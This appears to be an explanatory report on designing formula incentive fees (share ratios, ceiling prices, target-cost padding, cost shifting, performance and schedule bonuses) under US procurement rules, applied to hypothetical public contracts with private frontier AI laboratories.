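# Designing formula incentive fees that trade off cost, schedule and technical performance, with a safety term for frontier AI contracts

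## What a formula incentive fee is and when a buyer can use one

A formula incentive fee is a payment to a contractor that rises or falls by rules the two sides fix before the work begins. The rules set an amount of money for each dollar of cost saved, each month gained on the delivery date, and each unit of technical performance above a target. Governments have used such fees mainly to buy things that nobody has built before, such as new aircraft and missiles, where the buyer cannot set a fair price in advance or see everything the engineers do. A government, or a group of governments, that hired private laboratories to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) would face the same difficulty. It would also have to make sure that the laboratories did not cut back on safety to earn bonuses for speed and capability.

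The usual first example is the US Army's 1908 contract with Wilbur and Orville Wright. *Performance, Award Fee and Cost Incentives during System Design and Development* (Hildebrandt, 2010) sets out its terms. The aircraft had to carry two people weighing about 350 pounds together. The target price was $25,000 for a speed of 40 miles per hour, and the price would rise or fall by $2,500 for each mile per hour above or below that speed. The aircraft flew at 42 miles per hour, so the Army paid $30,000.

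Hildebrandt reads the $2,500 as an implicit value statement, meaning a declaration by the buyer of what a unit of performance is worth to it. The Wrights could use that number to make design decisions without asking the Army. A change that added a mile per hour was worth making only if it cost them less than $2,500. He also points out that the contract had no cost sharing. It was in effect a fixed-price contract with a speed incentive, so the Wrights bore their own costs.

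Formulas that also cover cost came into wide use half a century later. In the early 1960s the US Air Force was developing missiles in a hurry, often under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which paid the same fee whatever the work cost. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, thought this wasteful and ordered more use of cost incentives. By Hildebrandt's figures, cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts fell from 39 to 14 per cent of military procurement dollars between 1960 and 1964, while fixed-price-incentive contracts rose from 45 to 55 per cent.

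### Who carries which risk

These contracts are named for how the buyer and contractor divide the risk that the work proves harder than they expected. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the contractor carries that risk because the price stays the same whatever the costs. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the buyer carries it by reimbursing the contractor's allowable costs (those the rules accept as chargeable to the contract) and adding a fee that is fixed in dollars. Contractors that take on more cost risk tend to charge for it, and National Law Review's *Fixed-Price Contracting as Default* (2026) warns of larger buffers in their prices. But a contractor on a fixed fee earns nothing extra by saving money.

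A fee calculated as a percentage of actual cost would be worse than either, because the contractor would earn more by spending more. US law forbids such fees, and *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), keeps the ban. The FAR is the rulebook for US federal purchasing. Its Part 16 covers contract types, and the main ones range from those where the contractor bears all the risk to those where the buyer does, with formula contracts in between.

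| Contract type | What the buyer pays | Who bears a cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-fixed-price | One agreed price | The contractor |
| Fixed-price-incentive | Cost plus a profit that moves by formula, up to a ceiling price | Both, until the ceiling price takes effect; then the contractor alone |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee | Allowable cost plus a fee that moves by formula between a minimum and a maximum | Both, while the fee still moves; beyond that the buyer alone |
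| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | Allowable cost plus a set fee | The buyer |
| Cost-plus-award-fee | Allowable cost, sometimes a base fee, and a further fee that the buyer sets by judgement | The buyer, though poor cost control can lower the award |

The award fee in the last row is the main alternative to a formula. A board of officials reviews the contractor's work at set intervals, and a designated official decides how much of the available fee it has earned. Under the US rules, the government alone makes that decision. An award fee suits work too complex or uncertain for objective targets, and it lets the buyer allow for circumstances that nobody foresaw. But this flexibility means that the contractor, unlike the Wrights, cannot work out beforehand what a given choice will earn.

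Raters also tend to be generous. Hildebrandt says that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, criticised the Defense Department in 2005 for fees it considered excessive, and that high awards were common. He compares this with ordinary staff appraisals, where one study found that about 77 per cent of employees received one of the top two grades out of five.

Defence policy has since moved back towards formulas. Under the *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026), issued by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), contracting officers must measure performance by objective criteria as far as possible. They may not choose a cost-plus-award-fee contract to avoid the work of developing objective targets. Where only some important matters can be measured, the preferred form combines a formula with an award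 fee, as the Navy's development contract for the F/A-18E/F fighter did in the 1990s.

One of the department's award-fee rules already concerns safety. If a contractor's gross negligence or recklessness causes serious injury or death among government personnel, the contracting officer must consider reducing or denying the award fee and recovering fee already paid. The rule does not cover harm to the public, and it depends on a conviction or a formal finding of fault, which may come long after the harm.

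### What a formula needs

A formula works only if both sides accept the target it is based on. A target cost that is too high rewards the contractor for ordinary work, and one that is too low penalizes good work. For this reason, US agencies may use a standard fixed-price-incentive contract only when they have enough cost or pricing information at the first negotiation to set realistic targets. If that information will come a little later, they can use a variant in which the parties agree on initial targets and a ceiling price at the outset, then negotiate firm targets at a point in production specified in the contract.

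Targets are also different from minimum requirements. Under the rewritten Part 16, the fee rises when performance beats a target and falls when performance misses it, but the contractor must meet the minimum whatever the fee. A buyer therefore has to decide, for each thing it wants, how much to require and how much more to pay for. For safety, the first decision may well matter more.

Both sides must be able to measure the result and get the same answer. The US rules give physical examples, such as a missile's range, an aircraft's speed and an engine's thrust. Either side can check an aircraft's speed by timing it over a measured course. Much of what a buyer would want from an AI developer can't be measured as reliably, and a formula that pays on a poor measure gives the contractor a reason to improve the measured number and neglect what the buyer wants.

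The contractor must also be able to influence the result. In large programmes, the buyer causes much of the change in cost and schedule. Hildebrandt cites a 2008 analysis by the research organisation RAND that attributed about two thirds of cost growth to government decisions. A fee that fell with every dollar of that growth would penalise contractors for those decisions. Under US rules, delivery incentives should make provision for delays that the government causes or that are beyond the contractor's control. In an AI contract, the buyer might supply the computing power or have to approve each large training run, and the incentive would need to make the same provision for any delay on the buyer's side.

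A contractor also needs some design freedom to influence the result. Hildebrandt notes that a specification with a minimum acceptable value and a higher desired value lets the contractor choose between, say, more range and less weight. A detailed design specification removes most of that freedom, and therefore most of the reason for an incentive.

### The US rules in October 2026

The American rules are the most developed, and a buyer elsewhere can borrow from them without adopting them. The FAR would not bind a joint international project, whose members would write their own procurement rules. However, it could apply to contracts that a US agency signed on the project's behalf.

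The central rule for a fee with several dimensions is that a contract may offer incentives for performance or delivery only if it also contains a cost incentive or a cost constraint. Suppose the Army had reimbursed the Wright brothers' costs and still paid them a bonus of $2,500 per mile per hour. The Wrights would then have gained $2,500 by buying a $20,000 engine that added one mile per hour, and the Army would have paid $22,500 for an improvement it valued at $2,500. Under the actual contract, the Wrights would have had to buy that engine with their own money, so they had no reason to want it. A fixed price is itself a cost constraint, and the rewritten Part 16 still allows a buyer to add performance or delivery incentives to a firm-fixed-price contract, as the Army did.

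Under the codified version of the rule, *16.402-4 Structuring multiple-incentive contracts*, a properly structured arrangement should motivate outstanding results in every area and also "compel trade-off decisions among the incentive areas". The reasoning was that cost, technical performance and delivery depend on one another, and that a contractor may be unable to excel at all of them. If it can't, it has to give something up, and it can use the formula to work out which sacrifice reduces its fee least, which is ideally also the one the buyer minds least.

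The rewrite keeps this text as section 16.403-4 but softens one verb, so a contract should now "encourage trade-offs" rather than compel them. The change probably matters little in practice, because once each dimension has a price, a contractor that cannot have everything will make trade-offs either way. The binding requirement that every multiple-incentive contract include a cost incentive or constraint remains almost word for word. If an AI contract's formula treats safety as one more incentive area beside speed and capability, a contractor that trades some safety away is doing what the contract was designed to make it do.

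Much of the advice on how to build these contracts is expected to appear in a separate guide, the FAR Companion. Koses's *Support of Executive Order 14402* gives instructions to buyers at the General Services Administration (the agency that handles much of the government's common purchasing) and lists topics expected to appear in the guide as best practice. These include using technical performance incentives and structuring fixed-price-incentive and cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts.

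The rewrite is still legally provisional. Agencies apply it through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the codified regulation. The General Services Administration has done so since 3 November 2025 and defence contracting officers since 16 March 2026. The FAR Council, which is responsible for the regulation, published Part 16 as a proposed rule on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the Council has given no date for a final rule. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* lists the main changes to Part 16 and mentions none to the multiple-incentive text. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the present wording will stand.

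Executive Order 14402, issued on 30 April 2026 between the rewrite and the proposed rule, made fixed-price contracts the default for federal agencies, on the ground that cost reimbursement gives contractors little reason to control costs (*Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, Federal Register, 2026). A contracting officer who wants any other type must justify it in writing to the head of the agency. The agency head must also approve such a contract if it exceeds $100 million at the Department of War, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security or $10 million elsewhere. A contract to develop a frontier AI system would very likely exceed all four thresholds.

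As worded, the order exempts research and development from the agency head's approval but not from the written justification. Agencies apply a looser version, *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), which exempts research and development from the entire new justification procedure. The contracting officer must still explain in the acquisition plan or the contract file why a fixed price would not be suitable, and a senior official must sign a finding that an incentive contract is in the government's interest. A US agency could therefore use a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract for frontier AI research without its head's approval.

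The rule for fixed-price-incentive contracts is less clear. Wiley's earlier alert, *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026), explains that they need no justification when the incentive depends only on factors other than cost. The rewritten text also classes the cost-sharing kind as fixed-price, but the express exemption does not mention it. This doesn't matter for a research contract, because the research exception covers it either way.

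A fee with an unusual safety term is still possible, because the rewritten Part 16 permits contract types that it does not describe, provided they serve the government's interests and no statute or regulation prohibits them. Koses describes this as a deliberate move from a restrictive framework to a permissive one.

### A private laboratory as contractor

A laboratory that takes on such work remains a private company. The public project pays for an agreed scope of work and has no general say over the rest of the business. If the project reimburses costs, the laboratory needs an accounting system that can separate the contract's costs from all its others. For an AI developer, this means deciding how much of a data centre, a researcher's salary or a failed training run belongs to the project. The project pays only allowable costs, up to an estimated total that the laboratory exceeds at its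 own risk unless the contracting officer agrees. The project also needs its own staff to monitor performance and spending. US agencies may not use cost reimbursement for commercial products and services, so an agency that subscribes to a model already on the market would normally pay a fixed price. The laboratory keeps its customers, investors and competitors, and what it learns on the public project may help it with all three. That gain can be larger than the fee, and it can encourage the laboratory to work faster even where the formula does not.

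## Setting the target cost, share ratio and ceiling price

Suppose a public project hires a private laboratory to do AI development that both sides expect to cost $1,000 million. This is the target cost, and the formula measures savings and overruns against it. The parties must then agree on what the laboratory earns if it hits the target, how they split each dollar above or below it, and where the sharing stops. All figures in this example are in millions of dollars.

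### Cost-plus-incentive-fee

Take a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract with a target fee of 80 and a share ratio of 80/20, which makes the contractor's share, s, equal to 0.2. The laboratory then gains 20 cents of fee for each dollar it saves and loses 20 cents for each dollar it overspends:

fee = target fee + s × (target cost − actual cost) = 80 + 0.2 × (1,000 − actual cost)

The contract also sets a minimum fee of 20 and a maximum of 140, each 60 away from the target fee of 80. The fee changes by 20 cents per dollar, so it reaches these limits when the cost is 60 / 0.2 = 300 above or below the target of 1,000. The fee is therefore at its maximum at a cost of 700 and its minimum at 1,300. The span between these costs is the range of incentive effectiveness. Outside it, the fee is constant and the contract works like cost-plus-fixed-fee.

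| Actual cost | Fee | Buyer pays in total | Fee gained by saving one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 140 | 740 | Nothing |
| 700 | 140 | 840 | Nothing |
| 850 | 110 | 960 | 20 cents |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1,080 | 20 cents |
| 1,150 | 50 | 1,200 | 20 cents |
| 1,300 | 20 | 1,320 | 20 cents |
| 1,400 | 20 | 1,420 | Nothing |

An overrun of 300 reduces the laboratory's fee by 60 and costs the project 240. The laboratory still recovers all its allowable costs, so it cannot make an accounting loss on the contract.

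The minimum and maximum fees have to be set as amounts of money. The Department of Defense's *Guidance on Using Incentive and Other Contract Types* (2016), which American defence buyers still follow, points out that a minimum set as a percentage of actual cost would create a percentage-of-cost fee, which is forbidden.

The same guidance warns negotiators against looking at the target cost and target fee alone. It compares three offers, each with a 70/30 share and a $130 million ceiling: a target cost of $94 million with a target profit of $13.8 million, $100 million with $12 million, and $112 million with $8.4 million. All three pay the contractor the same amount at every possible cost. In the running example, a target cost of 1,100 with a target fee of 60 would be equivalent to 1,000 with 80, provided the share and the fee limits stayed the same. A higher target cost therefore benefits a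 laboratory only if its target fee does not fall enough to offset the increase.

### Fixed-price-incentive

A fixed-price-incentive contract shares savings and overruns in the same way but limits the price instead of the profit. Take the same target cost of 1,000, a target profit of 100 and a ceiling price of 1,200. The target price is target cost plus target profit, or 1,100. Until the price reaches the ceiling, the buyer pays:

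price = target price + buyer's share × (actual cost − target cost)

The point of total assumption is the cost at which this price equals the ceiling. Setting the two equal and solving for cost gives:

PTA = target cost + (ceiling price − target price) / buyer's share

With a 50/50 share, the PTA is 1,000 + 100 / 0.5 = 1,200. At that cost the overrun is 200, and the laboratory's half of it equals its whole profit of 100. With a 70/30 share, the PTA is 1,000 + 100 / 0.7 = 1,142.9, and the laboratory still has a profit of 57.1 at that cost.

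| Actual cost | Profit at 50/50 | Profit at 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 160 |
| 900 | 150 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,100 | 50 | 70 |
| 1,142.9 | 28.6 | 57.1 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,300 | −100 | −100 |

At 70/30, the laboratory pays 30 cents of each overrun dollar until cost reaches 1,142.9, when its share jumps to the whole dollar. At 50/50, it pays more of the early overrun but doesn't pay the whole dollar until its profit is gone.

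Raising the ceiling price raises the PTA. Wifcon, a website on US federal contracting, works through a contract with the same proportions as the running example at a hundredth of the size. Scaled up, a 70/30 share puts the PTA at about 1,071 with a ceiling of 1,150 and about 1,286 with a ceiling of 1,300. The formula can also give a PTA above the ceiling price. If the target profit were only 80, a 50/50 share and a ceiling of 1,200 would put the PTA at 1,240. At that cost, the laboratory would already have lost 40. The Department of Defense tells negotiators who get such a result to check their arithmetic or rethink the arrangement.

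Under the codified rule, *16.403 Fixed-price incentive contracts*, the buyer pays the laboratory provisional billing prices during the work. Either side can ask to adjust these prices within the ceiling once it becomes clear that the final cost will differ substantially from the target. After completion, the parties agree on the final cost and apply the formula.

If costs pass the ceiling price, the laboratory must still finish the job, with no limit on its loss. The 2016 guidance therefore accepts fixed-price-incentive contracts for major development programmes only when the requirements are firm and the technical risk is low. The contractors must also have experience of the product, enough money to absorb an overrun and a prospect of later sales that would make them carry on. The guidance calls it "unrealistic to believe contractors will simply accept large losses". Frontier AI development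 would struggle to meet the conditions on requirements and technical risk, so a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract is more likely. A fixed-price-incentive contract could suit a later stage, such as adapting a finished model for a defined use.

### How large the contractor's share should be

Economists have modeled the share ratio in two main ways, which give different answers because they rest on different assumptions about what the contractor can do unseen.

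One approach treats the share purely as a way to divide risk. Each party has a risk tolerance, τ, measured in dollars: the larger it is, the less the party would pay to be rid of a given gamble. If the cost is uncertain with variance σ² and roughly follows a bell curve, bearing a fraction w of it is as bad as paying a certain sum of w²σ²/2τ. The parties' combined burden is then

s²σ²/2τC + (1 − s)²σ²/2τG

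where C stands for the contractor and G for the government. It is smallest when s/τC = (1 − s)/τG, and this gives the result that Hildebrandt reports:

s = τC / (τG + τC)

Two equally risk-tolerant parties should split 50/50. If the buyer can tolerate four times as much risk as the contractor, the buyer should take 80% and the contractor 20%. The variance cancels out, so a very uncertain project gets the same share ratio as a predictable one, which Hildebrandt admits is contrary to what most people expect.

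The result assumes that both parties have exponential utility, meaning that their dislike of a given gamble does not change as they get richer, and that both face the same uncertainty when they sign. It also assumes that the contractor learns the true costs after signing but before making its main design choices, and that every cost of those choices appears in its accounts. Under these assumptions, the share determines who bears the risk but does not affect how the contractor does the work. A large government can tolerate far more risk than any one company, so this model alone would push the contractor's share towards zero, where the fee is fixed.

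The case for a larger contractor share is that it rewards effort the buyer cannot see. A laboratory could lower the cost of the public contract by assigning its best engineers to it, but it would lose the work they might have done on its commercial models. That loss does not appear in the contract's accounts, and a fixed fee gives the laboratory no financial reason to accept it.

Hildebrandt points to a textbook treatment by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that yields a workable formula for this case. In a simple version, saving e dollars through hidden effort costs the contractor ke²/2 elsewhere, where k measures how quickly further savings become harder. A contractor that keeps a share s of each dollar saved stops when the next dollar costs it s, so it saves s/k. If the buyer is indifferent to risk, the share that leaves the two sides best off together is

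s = τC / (τC + kσ²)

The best share now depends on how uncertain the cost is. If a laboratory has a risk tolerance of 100 and would find it worthwhile to save 100 if it kept every dollar, k is 0.01. The best share is then 0.5 when the standard deviation of cost, σ, is 100, and falls to 0.2 when σ is 200. These inputs are invented, but they show how doubling the uncertainty can move a contract from 50/50 to 80/20.

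No project team will know a laboratory's risk tolerance or its k. Hildebrandt quotes William Rogerson, an economist who has studied defence procurement, as cautioning that the best contract changes greatly with details the government may be unsure about, and that the theory has been useful mainly for clarifying the incentives. The formulas are better used to judge whether the share should be large, which suits work whose cost the contractor can control and predict, or small, which suits work full of surprises.

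To set the share ratio and ceiling price, the Department of Defense starts from a list of risks. In its example, the target cost is $100,000, the target profit is $13,000, and the contractor has identified $6,000 of risks that the target leaves out. Half of the $6,000 is for the contractor's own past poor performance and half is for a subcontractor that may fail. The buyer decides how much profit the contractor should keep if all these risks occur. If the buyer chooses $10,000, the contractor loses $3,000 of profit on a $6,000 overrun, so its share of overruns is 50 per cent. Adding the $10,000 to the cost of $106,000 gives a ceiling price of $116,000. If the contractor has less control over the risks and the buyer thinks it should keep $11,500, its share is 25 per cent and the ceiling is $117,500.

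The contractor's share of savings can differ from its share of overruns. If the target cost lies in the middle of the likely range, the guidance recommends the same share for both. If the target is ambitious, an overrun is more likely than a saving, so the contractor should keep a large part of any saving and bear a small part of any overrun. If the target is generous, the shares should be reversed. The F/A-18E/F development contract had different shares for savings and overruns. In Hildebrandt's simplified version, the contractor kept 40 cents of each dollar below the target cost of 101 and bore 25 cents of each dollar above 105. Between 101 and 105 the fee did not change, probably because neither side could say exactly where the target should be.

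### Letting the contractor choose from a menu

All these methods need a believable cost estimate, and the laboratory usually knows more about its costs than the buyer does. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993), analysed a buyer who can observe the final cost but not how efficient the firm was to begin with or how hard it worked. They found that the buyer does better by offering several contracts and letting the firm pick one, because the choice reveals what the firm expects to spend.

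Suppose the project offers the laboratory a choice between the 80/20 contract described above, with a target fee of 80, and a 50/50 contract with a target fee of 56. Both have a target cost of 1,000 and fee limits of 20 and 140.

| Cost the laboratory expects | Fee at 80/20 | Fee at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | 110 | 131 |
| 900 | 100 | 106 |
| 920 | 96 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 56 |
| 1,100 | 60 | 20 |

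A laboratory earns more from the 50/50 contract if it expects to spend less than 920, and from the 80/20 contract if it expects to spend more. It therefore has a reason to choose according to its true cost estimate. If it insists its costs will be high but picks the 50/50 contract, its choice reveals that it expects to spend less than 920.

The buyer pays for this information. A laboratory that would have spent 900 under either contract now gets 106 instead of 100. But it also keeps 50 cents of each further dollar it saves, instead of 20, and if this leads it to cut its costs by another 12, the buyer recovers the extra 6. In Laffont and Tirole's full solution, the most efficient firm takes what amounts to a fixed-price contract and keeps everything it saves, while less efficient firms take contracts that let them keep progressively smaller shares of their savings. The buyer deliberately accepts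 weaker effort from the less efficient firms, because letting them keep more would tempt efficient firms to pose as inefficient ones.

The menu works only if the buyer doesn't change the contract after the laboratory chooses it. If the buyer took a laboratory's choice of 50/50 as evidence that its target cost was too high, and then reopened the target, laboratories would learn to choose 80/20. The theory also assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk. A cautious laboratory might choose 80/20 because it fears an overrun, and the buyer would then mistake its caution for a sign of high costs.

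The 2016 guidance describes a small menu of this kind, without using the term. When the contractor insists on a higher target cost than the government thinks necessary, the government can offer to accept that cost with less profit and an 80/20 share, while keeping its original 50/50 offer open. According to the guidance, a contractor that really believed it could do the work for the government's figure would be better off with the original offer.

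### The American starting point after the 2026 rewrite

US defence buyers begin fixed-price-incentive contracts from a 50/50 share and a ceiling of 120 per cent of target cost, the same terms as in the first version of the example above. Under the codified defence rule, *216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts*, these two numbers are the "point of departure", and contracting officers are to pay particular attention to share lines and ceilings.

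In its 2026 rewrite, the Department of War moved both numbers from the regulation to the accompanying guidance, which states that they are not mandatory. The rewrite also drops the instruction to give this contract type particular consideration when a programme moves from development to production. Officers must now judge each case by its risks.

The guidance bases the 50/50 share on a target cost that the contractor is as likely to beat as to miss, and the 120 per cent ceiling on the contractor very probably finishing within it. If either assumption fails, the corresponding number should change. The guidance gives the example of a prime contractor that has passed half its cost to subcontractors at firm fixed prices. In the running example, if a laboratory had bought 500 of computing capacity at a fixed price, the ceiling of 1,200 would leave 200 for overruns on the remaining 500, or 40 per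 cent. A lower ceiling would then be fairer to the buyer.

The department expects these terms to suit work entering production, when most of the technical risk has gone. For development of major defence systems, it prefers cost reimbursement. It also advises against incentives on cost alone in advanced development if the work will involve many major technical changes or events outside the contractor's control may affect the cost. For a first development contract, it suggests small fee adjustments for cost and significant ones for performance, then making cost control the main concern in later contracts. A first frontier AI contract on these principles would look more like the 80/20 example than the 50/50 one.

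### Padded targets and understated targets

A contractor can raise its fee by doing the work more cheaply or by negotiating a higher target cost, and the second may be easier. If the laboratory in the cost-plus-incentive-fee example negotiates a target cost 100 higher and the target fee stays at 80, it earns an extra 20 at any cost between 800 and 1,300 without having saved anything. With a 50/50 share ratio, the same increase is worth 50. A larger contractor share therefore strengthens the incentive to inflate the target as well as the incentive to save.

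Negotiating profit and ceiling as percentages of target cost makes this worse. In the 50/50 fixed-price-incentive contract, raising the target cost from 1,000 to 1,100 raises a 10 per cent profit from 100 to 110 and a 120 per cent ceiling from 1,200 to 1,320. A laboratory that then does the work for 1,000 earns 160 instead of 100, and it also has more room for an overrun.

The clearest sign of padding is that a contractor's costs keep finishing well below target. The Department of Defense says conservative estimates have caused large underruns in its sole-source contracts, where no competitor holds the estimate down. It prefers fixed-price-incentive contracts to firm-fixed-price contracts until actual costs come within 2 to 4 per cent of estimates, because the incentive contracts let the buyer recover part of the padding.

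The buyer's main defence is to offer worse terms for a target higher than the evidence supports. It first works out a challenging but achievable target and offers its best terms at that figure. It may initially allow nothing for costs the contractor cannot support, then raise the target if the contractor produces evidence, but not merely because the contractor refuses to move. In the guidance's example, new facts justify raising the target from $100 million to $105 million, and the contractor keeps its 15 per cent profit and 80 per cent share of any savings. When the buyer concedes a further $3 million just to close the deal, it cuts the profit rate to 13.19 per cent and the contractor's share of savings to 50 per cent. A contractor that could do the work for $95 million would earn about $23.8 million with the $105 million target, but only $20.7 million with the $108 million target.

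This defence works only if the buyer can make its own estimate. A buyer of aircraft can look at what earlier aircraft cost. For frontier training runs, the laboratories hold the best cost records, and a project would need access to those records before it could call any target achievable.

Follow-on contracts further complicate setting these terms. In a memorandum reported by ExecutiveGov in autumn 2026, the Department of War confirmed that contractors keep their negotiated share of savings under fixed-price-incentive contracts, but said it will consider past efficiencies when it prices later production lots. The buyer has good reason to do this, but a laboratory that expects a larger second contract may then hold back a saving, because revealing it now would lower the next target cost.

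Targets can also be too low. Wifcon describes how US shipbuilders in the 1970s and 1980s bid below their expected costs to win Navy work as their commercial market shrank. In two cases the Navy saw a strong possibility that the cost would exceed the ceiling price. A loose formula makes such bids safer for the contractor. In Wifcon's example, the target cost is $100 million, the target profit 10 per cent, the share 95/5 and the ceiling 135 per cent. A contractor that privately expects to spend $129.8 million, nearly 30 per cent over target, can sign this contract and still make a 4 per cent profit.

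Officials may have their own reasons to accept a low target. Wifcon cites the Packard Commission, a presidential commission on defence management, which found that competition for programme approval within the government did not encourage realistic estimates. A high ceiling combined with a very small share for the contractor should therefore arouse suspicion. In 1976 Gordon Rule, the Navy's most senior civilian contracting official, objected to a cruiser contract on these grounds, complaining that the nominally fixed-price contract was close to cost-plus-fixed-fee. The target cost was $76 million, and a $14 million overrun would have reduced the shipbuilder's profit only from $9.7 million to $8.87 million.

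### Costs moved between contracts

A contractor with several contracts can also raise its profit, without reducing total costs, by moving a cost from one to another. The gain is the amount moved times the difference between its shares of cost under the two contracts. If it moves 10 from a 50/50 contract to a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, it gains 5. If the first contract has passed its point of total assumption, the contractor gains the full 10.

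An AI laboratory would probably be most tempted to shift costs to the public project from its commercial business, where it bears every dollar itself. Suppose it charges the project for 10 of computing time that really served a commercial model. Under the 80/20 formula, its fee falls by 2 but the project reimburses the 10, so the laboratory is 8 better off. Once the fee has reached its minimum, the laboratory is 10 better off. If its public and commercial work share equipment and staff, such a charge might not look false.

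The signs that a laboratory is shifting costs between contracts are mostly in the timing. Engineers' recorded hours may move to another contract just after the first one reaches its ceiling, or the laboratory may change how it divides a data centre's costs halfway through the work. Overheads also need watching. The Department of War notes that overhead rates change mainly because a company is spreading its fixed costs over more or less work. A laboratory that lost commercial customers could therefore charge the project more per hour without any misconduct. The department advises comparing the rates a contractor forecast in past years with the rates it actually charged.

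A project should settle the rules for dividing shared costs before it signs, and should have the right to audit the laboratory's records of computing use, including commercial use. The project may get less help from general accounting rules than earlier buyers did. ExecutiveGov reports that, under a September 2026 directive, the Department of War is to move contractors from the Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how they assign costs to government contracts, to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles. Those principles are mainly for reporting to investors and give much less detail on how to assign costs to particular contracts.

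### A fee that has stopped moving

A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract motivates the laboratory to control costs only while the expected final cost is inside the range of incentive effectiveness. If the laboratory's forecast reaches 1,350, it has to save more than 50 before its fee rises. If it doubts that it can, the fee gives it no reason to try, and the project reimburses every further dollar. The maximum fee has the same effect at low costs, because a laboratory on course for 690 earns no extra fee by reaching 650.

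The Department of Defense describes an extreme cost incentive, a $1 million bonus for finishing at or below a set cost. Once a contractor can no longer meet that cost, the bonus gives it no reason to control spending. The buyer does best if the contractor misses by a single dollar. The department's guidance says that a cost incentive should never take this form.

The range should cover every cost the parties can reasonably foresee. Its width depends on the share and on how far the fee can move. With fee limits of 20 and 140, a share of 80/20 covers 700 to 1,300, while 50/50 covers only 880 to 1,120. Giving the contractor a larger share over the same range requires a wider gap between the minimum and maximum fees. Lowering the minimum to zero would extend the 80/20 range to 1,400, and the minimum could even be negative. In Hildebrandt's version of the F/A-18E/F contract, the cost-related part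 of the fee could fall to minus 2, which it reached when the cost was 28 per cent above target.

The project should compare each new cost forecast with the ends of the range. A forecast near 1,300 is a warning that the fee will soon stop working as an incentive, and the project may want to negotiate a new target. It should do this readily when it has itself changed the work or delayed the laboratory. If it also resets the target for ordinary overruns, the laboratory will expect a new target each time, and overspending will no longer reduce its fee.

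## Putting a price on technical performance and on time

A fee that depends only on cost gives a laboratory a reason to deliver less. If the laboratory in the running example saves 10 by stopping work on a model early, the 80/20 formula adds 2 to its fee, even if the project would have preferred to spend the 10 on a better model. Buyers therefore add bonuses for technical performance and for time. It is hard to set these bonuses so that the laboratory makes the same decisions the project would make if it could see the laboratory's costs.

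### The contractor's share times the value

An Air Force Academy research team worked out the standard answer in the 1960s. Hildebrandt illustrates it with a buyer who values an increase in a system's reliability from 0.96 to 0.98 at $10 million. The contractor's share of cost is 0.3. If the contractor spends $10 million on the improvement, cost sharing takes $3 million off its profit, so a bonus of $3 million leaves it no better and no worse off. The buyer is indifferent at the same point, because it gets $10 million of value for $10 million. The general rule is

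P = s × B

where P is the bonus for an improvement, s is the contractor's share and B is what the improvement is worth to the buyer.

The contractor's decision then depends on what the improvement would cost. In millions of dollars:

| Cost of the improvement | Bonus | Profit lost through cost sharing | Contractor's net gain | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
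| 12 | 3 | 3.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

At $9 million the contractor goes ahead and both sides gain. At $12 million it declines, which spares the buyer a loss. (Hildebrandt gives the buyer's gain and loss as $1 million and $2 million, which are the totals for both parties. The last column deducts the bonus and the buyer's 70 per cent of the cost.)

This works whatever the improvement costs. If it costs C, the contractor nets P − sC, which equals s(B − C) when P = sB. The buyer nets B − P − (1 − s)C, which then equals (1 − s)(B − C). Both therefore gain when the improvement is worth more than it costs and lose when it is worth less.

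The buyer doesn't need to know C in advance. The contractor learns it during the work, and the buyer may never learn what the alternatives would have cost. At the end, the buyer needs only the total allowable cost and the measured performance.

In the running example, the project values each month gained on the delivery date at 25 and each capability point (one point on the agreed test) at 10. With a contractor's share of 0.2, the bonuses are 5 a month and 2 a point. If a laboratory can save a month by spending 20, it loses 4 through cost sharing and gains 5, so it spends the money. If saving the month would cost 30, the laboratory would lose 6 to gain 5, so it keeps the original date.

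Each extra point of performance usually costs more than the last. Suppose the first capability point above target would cost 4, the second 6, the third 8 and the fourth 11. The laboratory delivers three extra points, because the fourth would cost more than the 10 it is worth. If the work turns out to be 50% harder, the costs rise to 6, 9, 12 and 16.5, and the laboratory stops after two. The project would have made the same choice in both cases. In the first case, the laboratory has added 18 to the cost of the contract, possibly causing an overrun, but the project has received points worth 30. Hildebrandt therefore notes that an overrun may be in the government's interest.

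Paying the full value of an improvement as the bonus would be a common mistake. With a $10 million bonus and a cost share (s) of 0.3, Hildebrandt's contractor would be willing to spend up to $33.3 million on an improvement worth $10 million. The Wright brothers' bonus could equal the full value only because they bore all their own costs (s = 1).

### Costs and gains outside the accounts

The rule assumes that the contractor wants to maximize its fee on this contract and that every cost of an improvement appears in the contract's accounts. Suppose the laboratory could gain a capability point by moving good engineers from a commercial model, at a loss of 5 to its commercial business. The point is worth 10 to the project, so the move makes sense overall. But the laboratory would receive only 2 for the point, so it would not move the engineers.

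Hildebrandt proposes an award fee equal to the buyer's share of the hidden cost h, or (1 − s) × h. Here the award would be 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the laboratory would receive 6, lose 5 and go ahead. He derives the formula for activities that reduce cost and suggests a similar award for the quality of the engineers a contractor assigns. The formula works only if officials can judge the hidden cost afterwards. He thinks they often can, since they watch the work throughout and know which managers and engineers are on it. For an AI laboratory, they would also need to estimate how much those people would have earned the laboratory on other work, which seems much harder.

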